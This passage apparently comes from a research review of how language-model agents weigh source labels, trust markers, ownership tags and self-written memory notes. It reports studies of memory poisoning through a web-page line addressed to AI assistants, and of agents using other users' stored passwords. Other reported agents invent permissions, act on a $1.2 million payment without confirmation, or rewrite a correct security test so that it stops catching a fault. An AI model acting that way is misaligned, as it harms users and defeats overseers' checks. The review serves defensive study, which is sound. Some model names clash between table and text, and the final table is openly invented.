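Bronder concludes that the whole arrangement of messages matters, and that the results don't show that tool results have an authority of their own. The first two studies alone suggest that a tool result gives a claim authority that the assistant's own statement lacks. But the user had asked the model to retrieve a particular record, and only the tool result answered that request. When the user announced the plain text as a record too, the model followed it every time.

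These results seem to contradict those of Bhowal and Mahanta, where text in the model's own position had the strongest effect, but the positions differ. LLaVA-Med's false finding was part of the reasoning it was about to complete, and it had to answer. Claude's false code was in a finished earlier turn, with nothing to support it, and Claude could abstain. A researcher had also written the statement presented as Claude's, so its turn and style may not have made it look like something Claude had concluded.

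Bronder also added fields to the tool result, including the status "unchecked" and a notice that retrieving a record does not verify it. Claude still adopted the false code in 15 of 24 cases. When the record was true, it answered correctly in only 3 of 12 cases, compared with 11 of 12 without the added fields. The fields thus made Claude more cautious about true records without protecting it from false ones, although the samples are small and the order of the fields also changed.

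In a separate run where Claude could check codes with a reliable tool, it used the tool in all 144 conversations and never adopted a false code. This suggests that a model may use an unsupported record because it has nothing better, which is a reasonable way to complete the task. Bronder's studies cover one model and one artificial task, and the adoption rate for tool results halved between two runs four days apart.

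### Trusted and untrusted sources in agents' actions

In the studies so far, the planted claim was usually the best information the model had. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, studied agents that already had enough reliable information to choose the right action. In 450 tasks, a model had to choose a tool and fill in its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. The researchers added a statement that either supported the right action or suggested a different one, and marked its source as trusted and current or as untrusted and external.

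Five open models gave less weight to a statement marked as untrusted but did not ignore it. Their error rate was 6.7% without an added statement, 12.2% with a statement that competed with the right action and was marked as trusted, and 9.5% when the same statement was marked as untrusted. Changing only the marker changed the action in 5.4% of cases when the statement competed with the right action and in 1.7% when it supported that action.

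The prompt also included a policy explaining which sources could determine an action. Without it, the error rate with an untrusted competing statement was 14.9%. Most of the improvement from the policy was in Mistral Small and Llama 3.3 70B, and it did not help DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

An untrusted or outdated statement can also have no visible effect until better evidence is removed. In one task, a traveller had approved two bags, but the prompt also contained an old preference for four. Qwen3 4B chose two. It chose four when the researchers removed the approval, and two again when they also removed the old preference. This pattern of errors appeared in 2.4% of comparisons across the degraded tasks.

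### The "own" label beside other labels

The table compares how much adoption changed when researchers changed only the label on a text. The studies used different tasks and models, so only large differences between rows are meaningful. The row for Liao and colleagues gives the change in error rate because they did not report adoption in the same way.

| Study | Change of label | Model | Effect (points) |
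|---|---|---|---|
| Bhowal and Mahanta | "Evidence" to "your own earlier finding" | LLaVA-Med | −18.3 |
| Bhowal and Mahanta | "Evidence" to "your own earlier finding" | MedGemma | −1.0 |
| Bhowal and Mahanta | senior radiologist to student | LLaVA-Med | −0.2 |
| Bhowal and Mahanta | senior radiologist to student | MedGemma | −3.6 |
| Liao and colleagues | untrusted to trusted | five open models | +2.7 |
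| Zhu and colleagues | no label to "Instruction" | GPT-5.5 | +23.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues | no label to "Example" | GPT-5.5 | −61.0 |

The largest effects came from words that tell the model what to do with a text. Calling a text an instruction implies that the model should follow it, while calling it an example implies that it may be unrelated to the current question. Words that only identify a source had smaller effects. Of these, the "own" label had the strongest effect in LLaVA-Med, where it reduced reliance, but it had no detectable effect in MedGemma. These results don't support the idea that a model relies more on a claim when it is labeled as the model's own, though neither model is a general-purpose agent.

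### Naming the better source without following it

A small label effect could mean that a model doesn't understand what the label implies about reliability. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested this by separately measuring whether a model could identify the more reliable source and whether it acted on that knowledge.

In each scenario, two sources disagreed about a fact, such as which of two people had custody of an object. Trusted checks had confirmed seven of one source's eight earlier reports and four of the other's. In one prompt, the model named the source with the better record. In another, it chose between the two conflicting claims. The researchers then swapped the two sources' records and measured how much the choice changed:

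Δ = P(choose B | B's source has the better record) − P(choose B | A's source has the better record).

With two possible answers, a source that is right half the time provides no information, while a source that is right seven times out of eight makes its claim seven times as likely as the alternative. If nothing else distinguishes the two claims, a model should always follow the more accurate source, and Δ should be 100 points.

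| Model | Names the better source | Effect of swapping the records (Δ, points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

All six models could name the better source almost every time, but only GPT-6 Sol always followed it. Some of the others responded to features less relevant to reliability. Changing the order of the reports in the prompt shifted Qwen3.5 27B's choices by 43.7 points, while swapping the sources' records shifted them by 0.7 points. When a trusted record settled the question, the six models in the table were right in 97–100% of cases, so they differ mainly in how they weigh conflicting evidence.

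Zhang and colleagues then varied how the prompt presented the same information. Restating the relevant facts in plain prose raised Δ from 1.0 to 25.6 points for Qwen3.5 27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 for Qwen3.6 27B. Arranging the facts as a structured record added little, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised Δ to about 65 points for both models. Qwen3.5 9B stayed below 1 point with every version of the prompt, although it could name the better source in 87.2% of cases.

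## Source labels on stored memory entries

A stored line can return to an agent's prompt with a heading, a date or the name of a source attached. The support agent might read "notes from last week: customer is on the enterprise plan" or "a user states that the customer is on the enterprise plan". Zhang and colleagues found that models could usually name the more reliable of two sources even when they didn't follow it, so an agent may understand a label and still ignore it. Liao and colleagues changed trust markers within a single prompt, but note that this does not test whether models track sources through memory.

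Source labels are often lost when notes are written. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that the dominant methods for condensing memory often lose them. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), the developers discovered that their merging step silently dropped every source field that was not on a fixed list. When labels survive, their effect varies widely. In three studies from 2026, removing a heading from a note made models rely on the note more, attributing a claim to a user or an official record changed very little, and adding an owner's name to a stored password almost stopped agents from misusing it.

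### Heading, date, source and position

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested what happens when a stored note is out of date and the prompt also contains the correct value. In one scenario, an agent has to book a meeting room. A dated calendar entry under a heading for current context gives Room B, while an old note gives Room A. The model chooses from three options, and Hu and Ramachandran rotated their order so that a habit of picking the first would not affect the results. Reliance is the share of choices that follow the old note.

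They ran 150 such scenarios on four Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Without the old note, every model chose correctly at least 98% of the time. When the old note was plain, it misled the smallest model in 19% of cases and the others almost never. But when the researchers made the note look more plausible, for example by giving it a later date, the smallest model relied on it in 63% of cases and the largest in 100%.

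To find out which features caused this, Hu and Ramachandran varied four of them independently: whether the old note had a "NOTES" heading, whether its date was older or newer than the calendar entry's, whether its source was plain or official-sounding, and whether it came last or first. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of every scenario. The effect of one feature is the average reliance over the eight versions that have it, minus the average over the eight that don't. For the heading,

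Δ = ⅛ · Σ reliance(no heading, c) − ⅛ · Σ reliance(heading, c),

where *c* runs over the eight combinations of the other three features. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Change to the old note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the "NOTES" heading | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Date it newer than the calendar entry | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Give it an official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
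| Place it first instead of last | +22 | −1 (not significant) | −14 | −11 |

Removing the heading increased reliance at every size, so the heading seems to have made the models more careful rather than given the stored note more authority. Without it, the models may have taken the note for part of the current record, although Hu and Ramachandran did not test this explanation. Removing the heading also raised reliance in Llama models, by 14 points at 3 billion parameters and 33 points at 8 billion, but had no effect at 1 billion.

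The date mattered most for the two larger Qwen models. Reliance jumped as soon as the old note's date was one day later than the calendar entry's, and a bigger gap added little. The larger models were also better at reading the dates in a separate check, so they probably followed the false date because they understood it. Restoring the heading removed the jump in this experiment, but the heading can't have cancelled the date's effect in all 16 versions. The date's average effect in the 8B model was 56 points, and it could not have exceeded 50 if the date had mattered only in the half of the combinations without the heading.

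On average, an official-sounding source had a much smaller effect, which barely changed with model size. When the note's date was neutral, the source mattered less, but its effect grew with model size. Position was the only feature whose effect reversed. The smallest Qwen model relied more on a note that came first, and the two largest relied on it less. The smallest Llama model did not show the same preference, so the reversal may be specific to Qwen.

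Hu and Ramachandran also presented the same wrong item as a memory, a document or an earlier message. The 0.6B model followed it in 31% of cases when it was presented as a memory, 62% as a document and 22% as an earlier message. The 8B model followed it in 0% to 3% of cases in all three conditions. The models did not consistently follow a memory more often than a document, but all four followed it slightly more often than an earlier message.

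Labels could also help the models find the right answer. When the prompt contained both items unmarked, the models were right 37–49% of the time. Adding a source and a date to each item raised accuracy to 90% for the 4B model and 95% for the 8B model, but only to 79% and 72% for the two smaller ones. The researchers added the source and date together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. All four models reached at least 95% when the researchers deleted the old item. In another test, marking the calendar entry as authoritative cut reliance on the old note by 42 and 33 points in the two larger models and by at most 6 in the smaller ones. A written rule to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes increased reliance on the old note.

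These models are small by 2026 standards, and they received all information as fixed text in the prompt, with no live tool or retrieval system. The four features may affect larger models differently, especially since two of the effects changed with size between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters.

### Attribution on a confident claim

The old notes in Hu and Ramachandran's test competed with a current record, but Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested agents whose memory was their only evidence. An agent controls access to resources that require one of four clearance levels: viewer, editor, admin or owner. It can grant a request, deny it or escalate it. Alice is a viewer, but the memory in the prompt describes her as an admin. Kwon worded this false claim in seven ways and counted how often five models granted Alice access above her real level.

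| Wording of the memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement that she is an admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, with "a user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, from the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| She is "probably" an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
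| "Rumor has it" that she is | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| A tentative claim, with "a user thinks" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded as admin but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Once the sentence sounded certain, attributing it to a user changed the outcome substantially in only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Attributing it to an official record changed nothing, and neither did three other official origins Kwon tried, including "verified by IT" and a security audit. The pattern also held for an agent that approved expenses against a budget. Kwon concludes that agents respond to how confident the wording is and ignore the source.

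The evidence is weaker for the half of this claim about official origins. The agents granted every request that a real admin could make and refused only those that required an owner, so reliance could not have risen above 81%. The test therefore can't show whether an official origin adds authority. Testing that would require attaching an official origin to a tentative claim, where reliance had room to rise, and Kwon did not test this combination. The effect of attribution to a user also depends somewhat on the settings. All the figures in the table come from models that always choose their most probable output. When Kwon let GPT-4o mini sample its answers, its rate of granting access above Alice's level fell from 67% to 40% with "a user states". The other two models in that check did not change.

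Kwon also tested the reverse error, in which Alice was an admin but the memory described her as a viewer. When the memory was worded confidently, three models denied all of her legitimate requests, with or without an official source. A general tendency to grant access therefore doesn't explain the first result.

Some tentative wording had no more effect than attribution. When the claim was worded with "reportedly", four of the five models granted access 81% of the time, as if the claim were certain, and Llama did so 68% of the time. Kwon read the reasons that three of the models gave for 19 grants each. GPT-4o mini and Llama never treated "reportedly" as a sign of doubt and restated the claim as fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out in 18 of its 19 grants that nobody had verified the memory, but granted access anyway.

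A status label next to a confident claim was also unreliable. In one version of the access test, a note that the record had never been checked lowered Sonnet's rate of wrong grants from 77% to 18%, but left GPT-4o mini and Qwen at 77%. Kwon argues that models can ignore a tag beside a sentence more easily than doubt expressed in the sentence itself. Instructing the models not to trust the memory and to escalate any decision that depended on it reduced wrong grants to zero in all five. But with the same instruction and a correct memory, every model escalated every request, so the instruction only stopped the agents from making decisions.

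The experiment used invented scenarios, with 72 requests for each combination of wording and model, and most of the five models date from 2024. In a further test, stronger models gave less weight to tentatively worded claims than weaker models did, and GPT-5.4 granted only 5% of requests when the claim was hearsay. Kwon did not report whether the source of a confident claim also affected GPT-5.4 more than it affected weaker models.

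### The owner of a stored password

Another kind of label names the person a stored item belongs to. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that serve several people from one shared memory, so a password saved while helping Alice may reappear when the agent helps Bob. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, and checked which account each action used and whether the other person's account had changed.

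With the five most relevant notes from shared memory in the prompt, another user's password was present for 84.7% of the apps that a task required. Agents rarely used these passwords. DeepSeek used them in none of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions and in three of 60 when the notes appeared as facts about the current user.

So and colleagues then made the mistake easier to make. They replaced the user's password for one app with another person's working password. The heading above the list described its contents as credentials from "my previous sessions" and invited the agent to log in with them. Two further versions put the passwords in descriptions of earlier sessions under a neutral heading, one with the owner's name and one without. Each of seven models attempted 35 tasks per version. The table shows the number of runs in which an agent acted in the other person's account.

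| Model | List, no owner | List, owner at end of line | List, owner at end and warning | Session note, no owner | Session note naming the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 31 | 23 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 16 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 28 | 23 | 18 | 0 |

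The last two columns differ only in the owner's name, so they give the cleanest measure of its effect. Across these tasks and an earlier set, naming the owner lowered misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. Sol, Luna and Grok hardly ever misused the unnamed session notes, so the evidence that names help comes from the other four models.

The researchers repeated the test with phone numbers as usernames to rule out the possibility that the agents had simply matched the owner's name to an email address in the username. DeepSeek and Sonnet each misused 17 of 35 passwords when the entries didn't name an owner and none when they did. Adding the owner's name only to the other person's line worked as well as adding it to every line.

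The name had much less effect at the end of a line. In the list format, a final tag giving the account owner left DeepSeek at 23 misuses and Sonnet at 28. Putting the owner in a field at the start of the line reduced these to 4 and 3, and writing the owner as a possessive, as in "Alice's Gmail", reduced them to 8 and 0. Because the three forms also differ in grammar, So and colleagues don't attribute the gap to position alone. The warning in the table's fourth column, that earlier sessions had sometimes been for other users, helped most models but left gpt-oss-120b at 23 misuses. Instructing the agent to use a password only if it belonged to the current user was also less effective than naming the owner in a session note, lowering Sonnet's misuses only from 31 to 25.

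An agent can act on an owner's name only if it knows whom it is serving. AppWorld normally starts each task with a line giving the user's name, email address and phone number. Without this line, agents misused a password in 9 of 95 runs even though the note named its owner, compared with 1 of 390 runs with the line.

Naming the owner could also discourage agents from using passwords they were entitled to use. To test this, So and colleagues used memories that contained only the user's own passwords. Agents without memory always looked up the password through AppWorld's official channel. Agents with memory looked it up in 8 or 9 of 35 runs with the list format, and in 14 to 26 with session notes that named the owner. Session notes without names led to about as many lookups, so most of the difference came from the format. When list lines began with the owner's name, DeepSeek and Sonnet each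 looked up the password in 10 of 35 runs, close to their rates for lists in the same period.

DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 each completed three to five fewer tasks with the session notes than with no memory. No format improved the success rate, because the agents could always look up the password. The study therefore can't show how much an agent would benefit from useful memory in a system without that option.

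### Why written ownership is not access control

A name in a note only affects what the agent chooses to do, and the password still works for anyone who submits it. In 3 of 105 runs with correctly named notes, the agent tried the current user's username with the other person's password. The login failed, but the agent had sent the password to the service.

The name can also be wrong. When So and colleagues wrote the current user's name beside the other person's password in session notes, DeepSeek misused the password in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19. In a list with the owner in a field at the start of each line, they misused it in 32 and 30 runs, about as often as with no label. The false name may have led to more misuse in the list because agents also relied more on stored passwords in that format when the memory was correct.

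A correct name can also be misused. In a small test, the researchers added an unverified sentence claiming that the named owner had authorised the agent to use the account. DeepSeek then acted in that account in 9 of 10 runs and Sonnet in 8. Neither did so in any run without the sentence. So and colleagues recommend taking the owner from a login that the system has verified and storing each user's memory separately, with the written name as a second layer of protection.

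Checking whether a task succeeded does not reveal these mistakes. In 29 runs across three models, the agent used another person's account and still passed AppWorld's official test. In one of these runs, DeepSeek ignored the owner tag, bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card, and passed all nine checks.

### Information and permission

An owner's name and the words "a user states" both identify a person, but they had very different effects. The name conflicts with the current user's identity, which is also in the prompt, and the agent had another way to get the right password. The words "a user states" conflict with nothing else in the prompt, and Kwon's agent had instructions to escalate if it could not reliably determine a clearance, but none about whose statement was enough to establish one. When Kwon added an official directory that listed Alice as a viewer, the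 three models tested made no wrong grants.

A source can also matter more when a prompt contains competing claims, because a model given only one claim has no better source to prefer. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) put two contradictory claims in one prompt, and 11 of 13 models preferred governments and newspapers to private individuals.

A label can also specify what an agent may do with an entry, beyond giving information about it. Zhan and colleagues compared these two uses. Their pairs of histories contain the same claim from different sources, and the agent may act on the claim only in the history where the user made it. They gave seven models the stored claim in several forms.

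| What the model received | Took the forbidden action | Took the permitted action |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with its source described in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim with a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim with a permission label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim with its source and a permission label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The two figures in the first row are almost equal because the claim reads the same in both versions, so the models had no basis for choosing when to act. Describing the source lowered forbidden actions by about 10 points. The general warning lowered permitted and forbidden actions equally, as did Kwon's instruction not to trust the memory. The permission label reduced forbidden actions to 5.8% without reducing permitted ones.

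The test uses three labels. An "authorized" entry can support a decision on the user's behalf. An "attested" entry records what a trusted source asserted but doesn't establish what the user wants. An "unendorsed" entry can serve as background but can't justify a protected action without the user's approval. The researchers supplied the correct label every time, so the results are a best case. Even then, GPT-5.4 mini took the forbidden action in 33.1% of cases with the label alone, and in 13.4% when the text also described the source.

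A permission label need not reflect whether a claim is true. For example, the memory system described in *Utility Under Attack* (2026) bases each entry's trust level only on the channel through which it arrived. Software can assign such a level without judging the content, and some systems enforce it outside the model.

The permission labels worked even on confidently worded claims. The bare claims in Zhan and colleagues' test, like the plain statements in Kwon's, gave no hint of where they came from, and the permission label still changed most of the models' decisions. If the support agent read "inferred from an invoice", it would still have to decide whether an inference is enough to grant a credit. The label "do not use for credits without checking the billing system" would settle the question, if the agent followed it.

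## Whether a self-written entry gets extra authority

The support agent will place too much trust in its note about the enterprise plan as a result of having written it only if four premises hold. The evidence is stronger for some of these premises than for others.

1. *The agent takes the line to be its own.* This is doubtful for a short line without a label, because models judging one text at a time do only slightly better than chance, but a label or the original conversation can supply the attribution.
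2. *Taking the line to be its own raises the agent's opinion of it.* This premise has the most support, since an "own" label raises ratings a little and a model's own turn can raise them a lot, although models in debates gave less weight to answers marked as their own.
3. *The better opinion becomes reliance.* This is the weakest premise, because the label "your own earlier finding" lowered reliance in one medical model and made no difference in another.
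4. *The added reliance is more than the line supports.* This remains open, because no experiment has yet isolated any added reliance on a memory entry that comes from its author.

Agents act on entries from their own earlier sessions, sometimes with serious results. They may do so because they wrote the entries, but the cause could also be the entries' content, wording or format, or the mere presence of a memory in the prompt.

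### Log lines that became permissions

Cerruti and colleagues tested what happens when a record of an agent's actions goes back into its memory. In their setup, a writer model keeps the list of permissions that a separate executor acts on. They took finished memories for 504 combinations of case, writer and executor, covering purchasing, cybersecurity and finance, and continued each one in two ways. In the first, after every request, software added a log line recording what the executor had done, and the writer updated the memory before the next request. In the control, the software added an irrelevant workspace notice instead, so the writer made just as many updates. The agent went through each case's requests three times.

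The writers created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's log lines, compared with 4 in the control that cited only the notices. In one case, the executor had correctly passed an unauthorised $5,700 order for coffee service to a human approver. The log line recorded this, along with the buyer, vendor, category and amount, and the writer turned it into an active permission for exactly that order. Three judge models reviewed 280 errors that entered through log lines and found, by majority vote, that in 271 of them the writer had read one of the agent's own actions as an approval.

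These invented permissions had only a small effect on what the agent did. After three rounds, it carried out unauthorised requests 2.7 points more often than in the control (95% interval 0.7 to 4.6). It carried out authorised requests 14.3 points less often (interval 10.8 to 17.8), a larger effect that had grown from 3.8 points after the first round and 11.4 after the second. The gap was widest in cybersecurity, where the agent carried out 62.9% of authorised requests with the log lines and 87.7% with the notices. The cybersecurity memories had also lost more of their genuine permissions, with 4.4 left per case against 5.8 in the control.

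Cerruti and colleagues have not traced which log lines led to these losses. A one-sentence instruction to record only permissions that an authorised approver had granted removed 91% of the invented records but did not restore the lost legitimate actions, so the two problems seem to have different causes. Repeated updating alone also causes some of the losses. In purchasing, the agent carried out 97.0% of authorised requests at the start, 72.6% after three rounds of empty notices and 63.5% after three rounds of log lines.

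The experiment shows an effect of the log lines' content but not of authorship, because the added lines differed in content between the two conditions and came from the same system in both. "Own log" is also a loose description, since software built each line from the executor's tool call, and the writer that misread it was a different model from the executor.

Writers make similar mistakes with statements by others. In a separate test, Cerruti and colleagues generated 108 purchasing histories in which coworkers or system status lines repeated an old permission after an approver had changed it. The final memory permitted 0.5% of unauthorised requests with no repetitions, 17.5% with two and 13.4% with four. To test whether authorship has an effect, researchers would have to log the same decisions under another agent's name and count the invented permissions again.

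The executors' behaviour does not reveal any extra authority for self-written entries either. When the memory contained a false permission, they acted on it in 99.0% of trials, although a different model had written it. That left almost no room to detect greater reliance on notes they had written themselves. After the researchers corrected the memory, the executors took the unauthorised action in 1 of 390 trials.

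### Notes against transcripts

In *The Memory Trap*, the same model writes a note and reads it in a later session, as the support agent does. The researchers first gave each model small coding chores, such as deleting a to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, the user objected with a remark like "you don't need to keep asking me". The model then finished the chore and wrote a note about the user.

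In a new session, the same model then received a task with much higher stakes. The prompt contained either the model's note, the raw transcript of the chore, or no memory. In one such task, a user asks the agent to apply a month-end payment configuration, and the details show that about $1.2 million would go to an unverified account. The researchers counted an action as unsafe if the agent went ahead without asking the user. The table gives the share of runs with an unsafe action, averaged over 100 everyday scenarios and 100 coding scenarios.

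| Model | No memory | Raw transcript | Self-written note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

All five models took more unsafe actions with a note than with no memory, and four of them also took more with a note than with a transcript. The difference between notes and transcripts was even larger in a second experiment, where the models repeatedly updated outdated software tests and then encountered a correct test that caught a real security fault. In 82.3% of runs with its own notes, Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote the correct test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 0.8% of runs with transcripts and 3.2% with no memory.

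The notes and transcripts differed in wording and format, so these gaps don't measure the effect of authorship. Both contained the model's own writing, since a transcript includes the model's replies, and each model read only material from its own sessions. Both also arrived in a user message under the heading "Your memory", with a statement that the text came from earlier sessions.

A judge model compared 599 notes with the instructions behind them and rated 93.0% of the notes as broader. For example, after one user said "Go ahead, no need to check with me" about deleting some benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Notes that the judge rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79.1% of the time, against 86.0% for notes with the broadest permission, so a note's stated scope explains only part of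 its effect.

Format may explain some of the rest. A transcript includes details that show how little was at stake in the chore, whereas a note usually reduces the episode to a preference. The advantage of notes also disappeared on 47 tasks in which the agent had to apply a batch of supposedly reviewed decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in about 83% of those runs with either notes or transcripts.

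The notes also describe what a user wants, so a model that follows one may be deferring to the user's wishes as described there, without giving any weight to having written the note.

Exchanging notes between models would help to separate these explanations. The researchers found that only 15% of GPT-5.6's notes about confirmation stated a standing rule, compared with 69–94% of the Claude models' notes. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 read GPT-5.6's notes under the same heading and took fewer unsafe actions, the reason could be the narrower wording or the different author. Having it also read GPT-5.6's account of the preference in Claude's broader wording could distinguish the two.

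### The presence of any memory

A memory in the prompt might change a model's behaviour regardless of its content. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested this with a memory about houseplants, in an audit of which news sources AI agents cite. Across six models, the irrelevant memory produced no detectable change in any of five outcomes. For example, the estimated change in how often the agents included a left-leaning outlet was −2.7 points (interval −7.3 to 2.0). Relevant memories, such as a preference for certain outlets, did change the citations, and these effects remained when the researchers used the houseplant memory as the baseline.

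Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, found that an ordinary earlier chat had some effect on a model's later answers. In his experiment, a user asked for help with a task such as organising a garage and mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. The model wrote notes about the chat and later answered unrelated questions, such as where to put a generator. Cahyono counted the answers that left out a critical point, such as the danger of carbon monoxide.

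With these notes in the prompt, the five models left out a critical point 3 to 14 percentage points more often than with neutral memory. But when he compared them with notes from the same chat without the anxious remark, only DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a clear increase, of 8 points. So part of the original effect came simply from having had an earlier chat. The houseplant result doesn't contradict this, because it concerned one fixed memory and a different kind of behaviour.

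Cahyono also found that models can write a stranger's words into their own notes. He had models summarise a web page that included one line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved it every time as the user's wish for very short answers without warnings. Afterwards, 93% of Gemini's answers and 84% of DeepSeek's left out a critical point, compared with 21% and 7% when the page had no such line. The model wrote the notes in both conditions, so this difference also comes from their content.

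### Notes written by another model

Developers sometimes replace the model behind an agent but keep its memory, so the new model reads notes that another model wrote while the task stays the same. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) tested this by having a Llama model and a Qwen model answer questions from free-form notes written by either model. The table shows how often each model answered correctly.

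| Reader | Notes by Llama | Notes by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Qwen | 33.9% | 47.2% |

Qwen and Llama both did better with Qwen's notes, so the results don't show a general advantage for self-written notes. Qwen did 13.3 points worse with Llama's notes than with its own, while Llama did 9.9 points better with Qwen's notes than with its own. The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the models' capabilities.

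Applying the approach of Żatuchin's grids to the same figures gives a rough estimate of the advantage of a model's own notes. The two cells where a model reads its own notes average 42.4%, and the other two average 40.7%. The difference of 1.7 points is about the size of the uncertainty that the study reports for each single figure. Averaged over the two readers, Qwen's notes led to scores 11.6 points higher than Llama's. When the memory had a fixed structure instead of free-form notes, Llama was right 84.6% of the time with its own entries and 84.5% with Qwen's.

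*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found a different result for coding agents. Memories from another model, whether stronger or weaker, helped the agents solve more tasks than they did with no memory, but memories from their own model helped most. The researchers suggest that memories may contain biases specific to the model that wrote them.

Both studies measure how well a model performs with a set of notes, not how much it relies on them. A model could do better with its own notes because they suit its way of working, even if it gives them no extra weight. Measuring reliance separately would require giving the model false or unsupported notes by each author and counting how often it follows them.

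### Authority through repetition

An agent's own entries can also gain influence by accumulating. If an agent reads a false entry, repeats it in an answer and stores the answer, the next session may retrieve two entries containing the same false claim.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied this loop with agents that answer from a store and write each answer back into it. Records are never removed. They made a share of the starting records false in some stores and measured how an agent's probability of copying a false answer depended on how many of the retrieved records were false.

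The probability rose with that number. But even when every retrieved record was false, copying depended on what the model already knew. For real facts, the models copied the false answer 71.1% of the time when their prior knowledge was weakest and 41.1% when it was strongest. A model has no prior knowledge of a customer's subscription plan, so the support agent would probably be closer to the first case.

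False records spread through this loop only if the agent copies them often enough. Suppose an agent retrieves *k* records at random from a store in which a small share *f* are false. It sees a false record with probability of about *k* · *f*. If it copies a lone false record with probability γ, a share of about *k* · *f* · γ of its new records will be false. False records spread when this exceeds *f*, which happens when γ is greater than 1/*k*. With five records per question, for example, false answers spread if the agent copies a lone false record more than 20% of the time. Comparing the measured copying rate with this threshold correctly predicted whether the share of false records would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs with real facts.

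The study never compares an agent's own false records with an equal number of false records written by someone else, so it shows the effect of repetition, not of authorship. Labels recording each entry's source changed the outcome only when they correlated with the truth. The results also depend on random retrieval, since switching to retrieval by similarity caused a 50-point change in the share of stores that false records took over.

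A store like this could give the agent's guess about the enterprise plan more authority than it deserves, even if the agent had no tendency to favour its own text, because copies of the guess would look like independent confirmation. Forged entries written in the style of an agent's own reasoning can also mislead it.

### Crossing author, label and wording

Searches of preprints posted since December 2025 found no study of agent memory that independently varies an entry's true author and its labeled author. Khullar and colleagues varied both the stated author and the true origin, but of actions that a model rated. So and colleagues used a similar method, keeping a stored password the same and changing only how the note attached an owner to it, but their study concerned ownership rather than authorship.

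The missing experiment could be fairly small if it tested only a single reading of a single sentence. Two models would work from the same customer records, and each would write a firm one-sentence note about each customer, such as "customer is on the enterprise plan", and a hedged one, such as "customer may be on the enterprise plan". One of the models would then receive a note labeled "your own note", labeled "another model's note" or unlabeled, regardless of which model wrote it. Two writers, three label conditions and two wordings give 12 versions for each customer.

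The experiment should include the hedged versions because the agents tested by Kwon responded far more to how confident a claim sounded than to its stated source. The notes' position, date and heading format should stay fixed, since Hu and Ramachandran found that such features change reliance on old notes. The reader should also have no way to check the customer's plan, or it may do so and ignore the note.

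The invented results below are in points of reliance, measured against an agent that grants the credit in 20% of runs without any note.

| Wording | True author | "Your own note" | "Another model's note" | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | reader | 58 | 42 | 50 |
| Firm | other model | 52 | 40 | 46 |
| Hedged | reader | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Hedged | other model | 18 | 12 | 15 |

The author effect compares notes by different authors under the same label and averages over the labels. For firm wording, it is

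⅓ · [(58 − 52) + (42 − 40) + (50 − 46)] = 4 points.

The label effect compares the two labels on notes by the same author and averages over the authors:

½ · [(58 − 42) + (52 − 40)] = 14 points.

The 14-point difference has two equal parts. Compared with no label, the "own" label raises reliance by an average of 7 points, and the "another model's" label lowers it by 7.

The interaction measures whether the label matters more on notes that the reader really wrote:

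(58 − 42) − (52 − 40) = 4 points.

If the interaction is zero, false labels have as much effect as true ones, as they did when Chae and colleagues had judges rate story ingredients. A positive interaction suggests that the reader gives a label more weight when the sentence also resembles its own writing.

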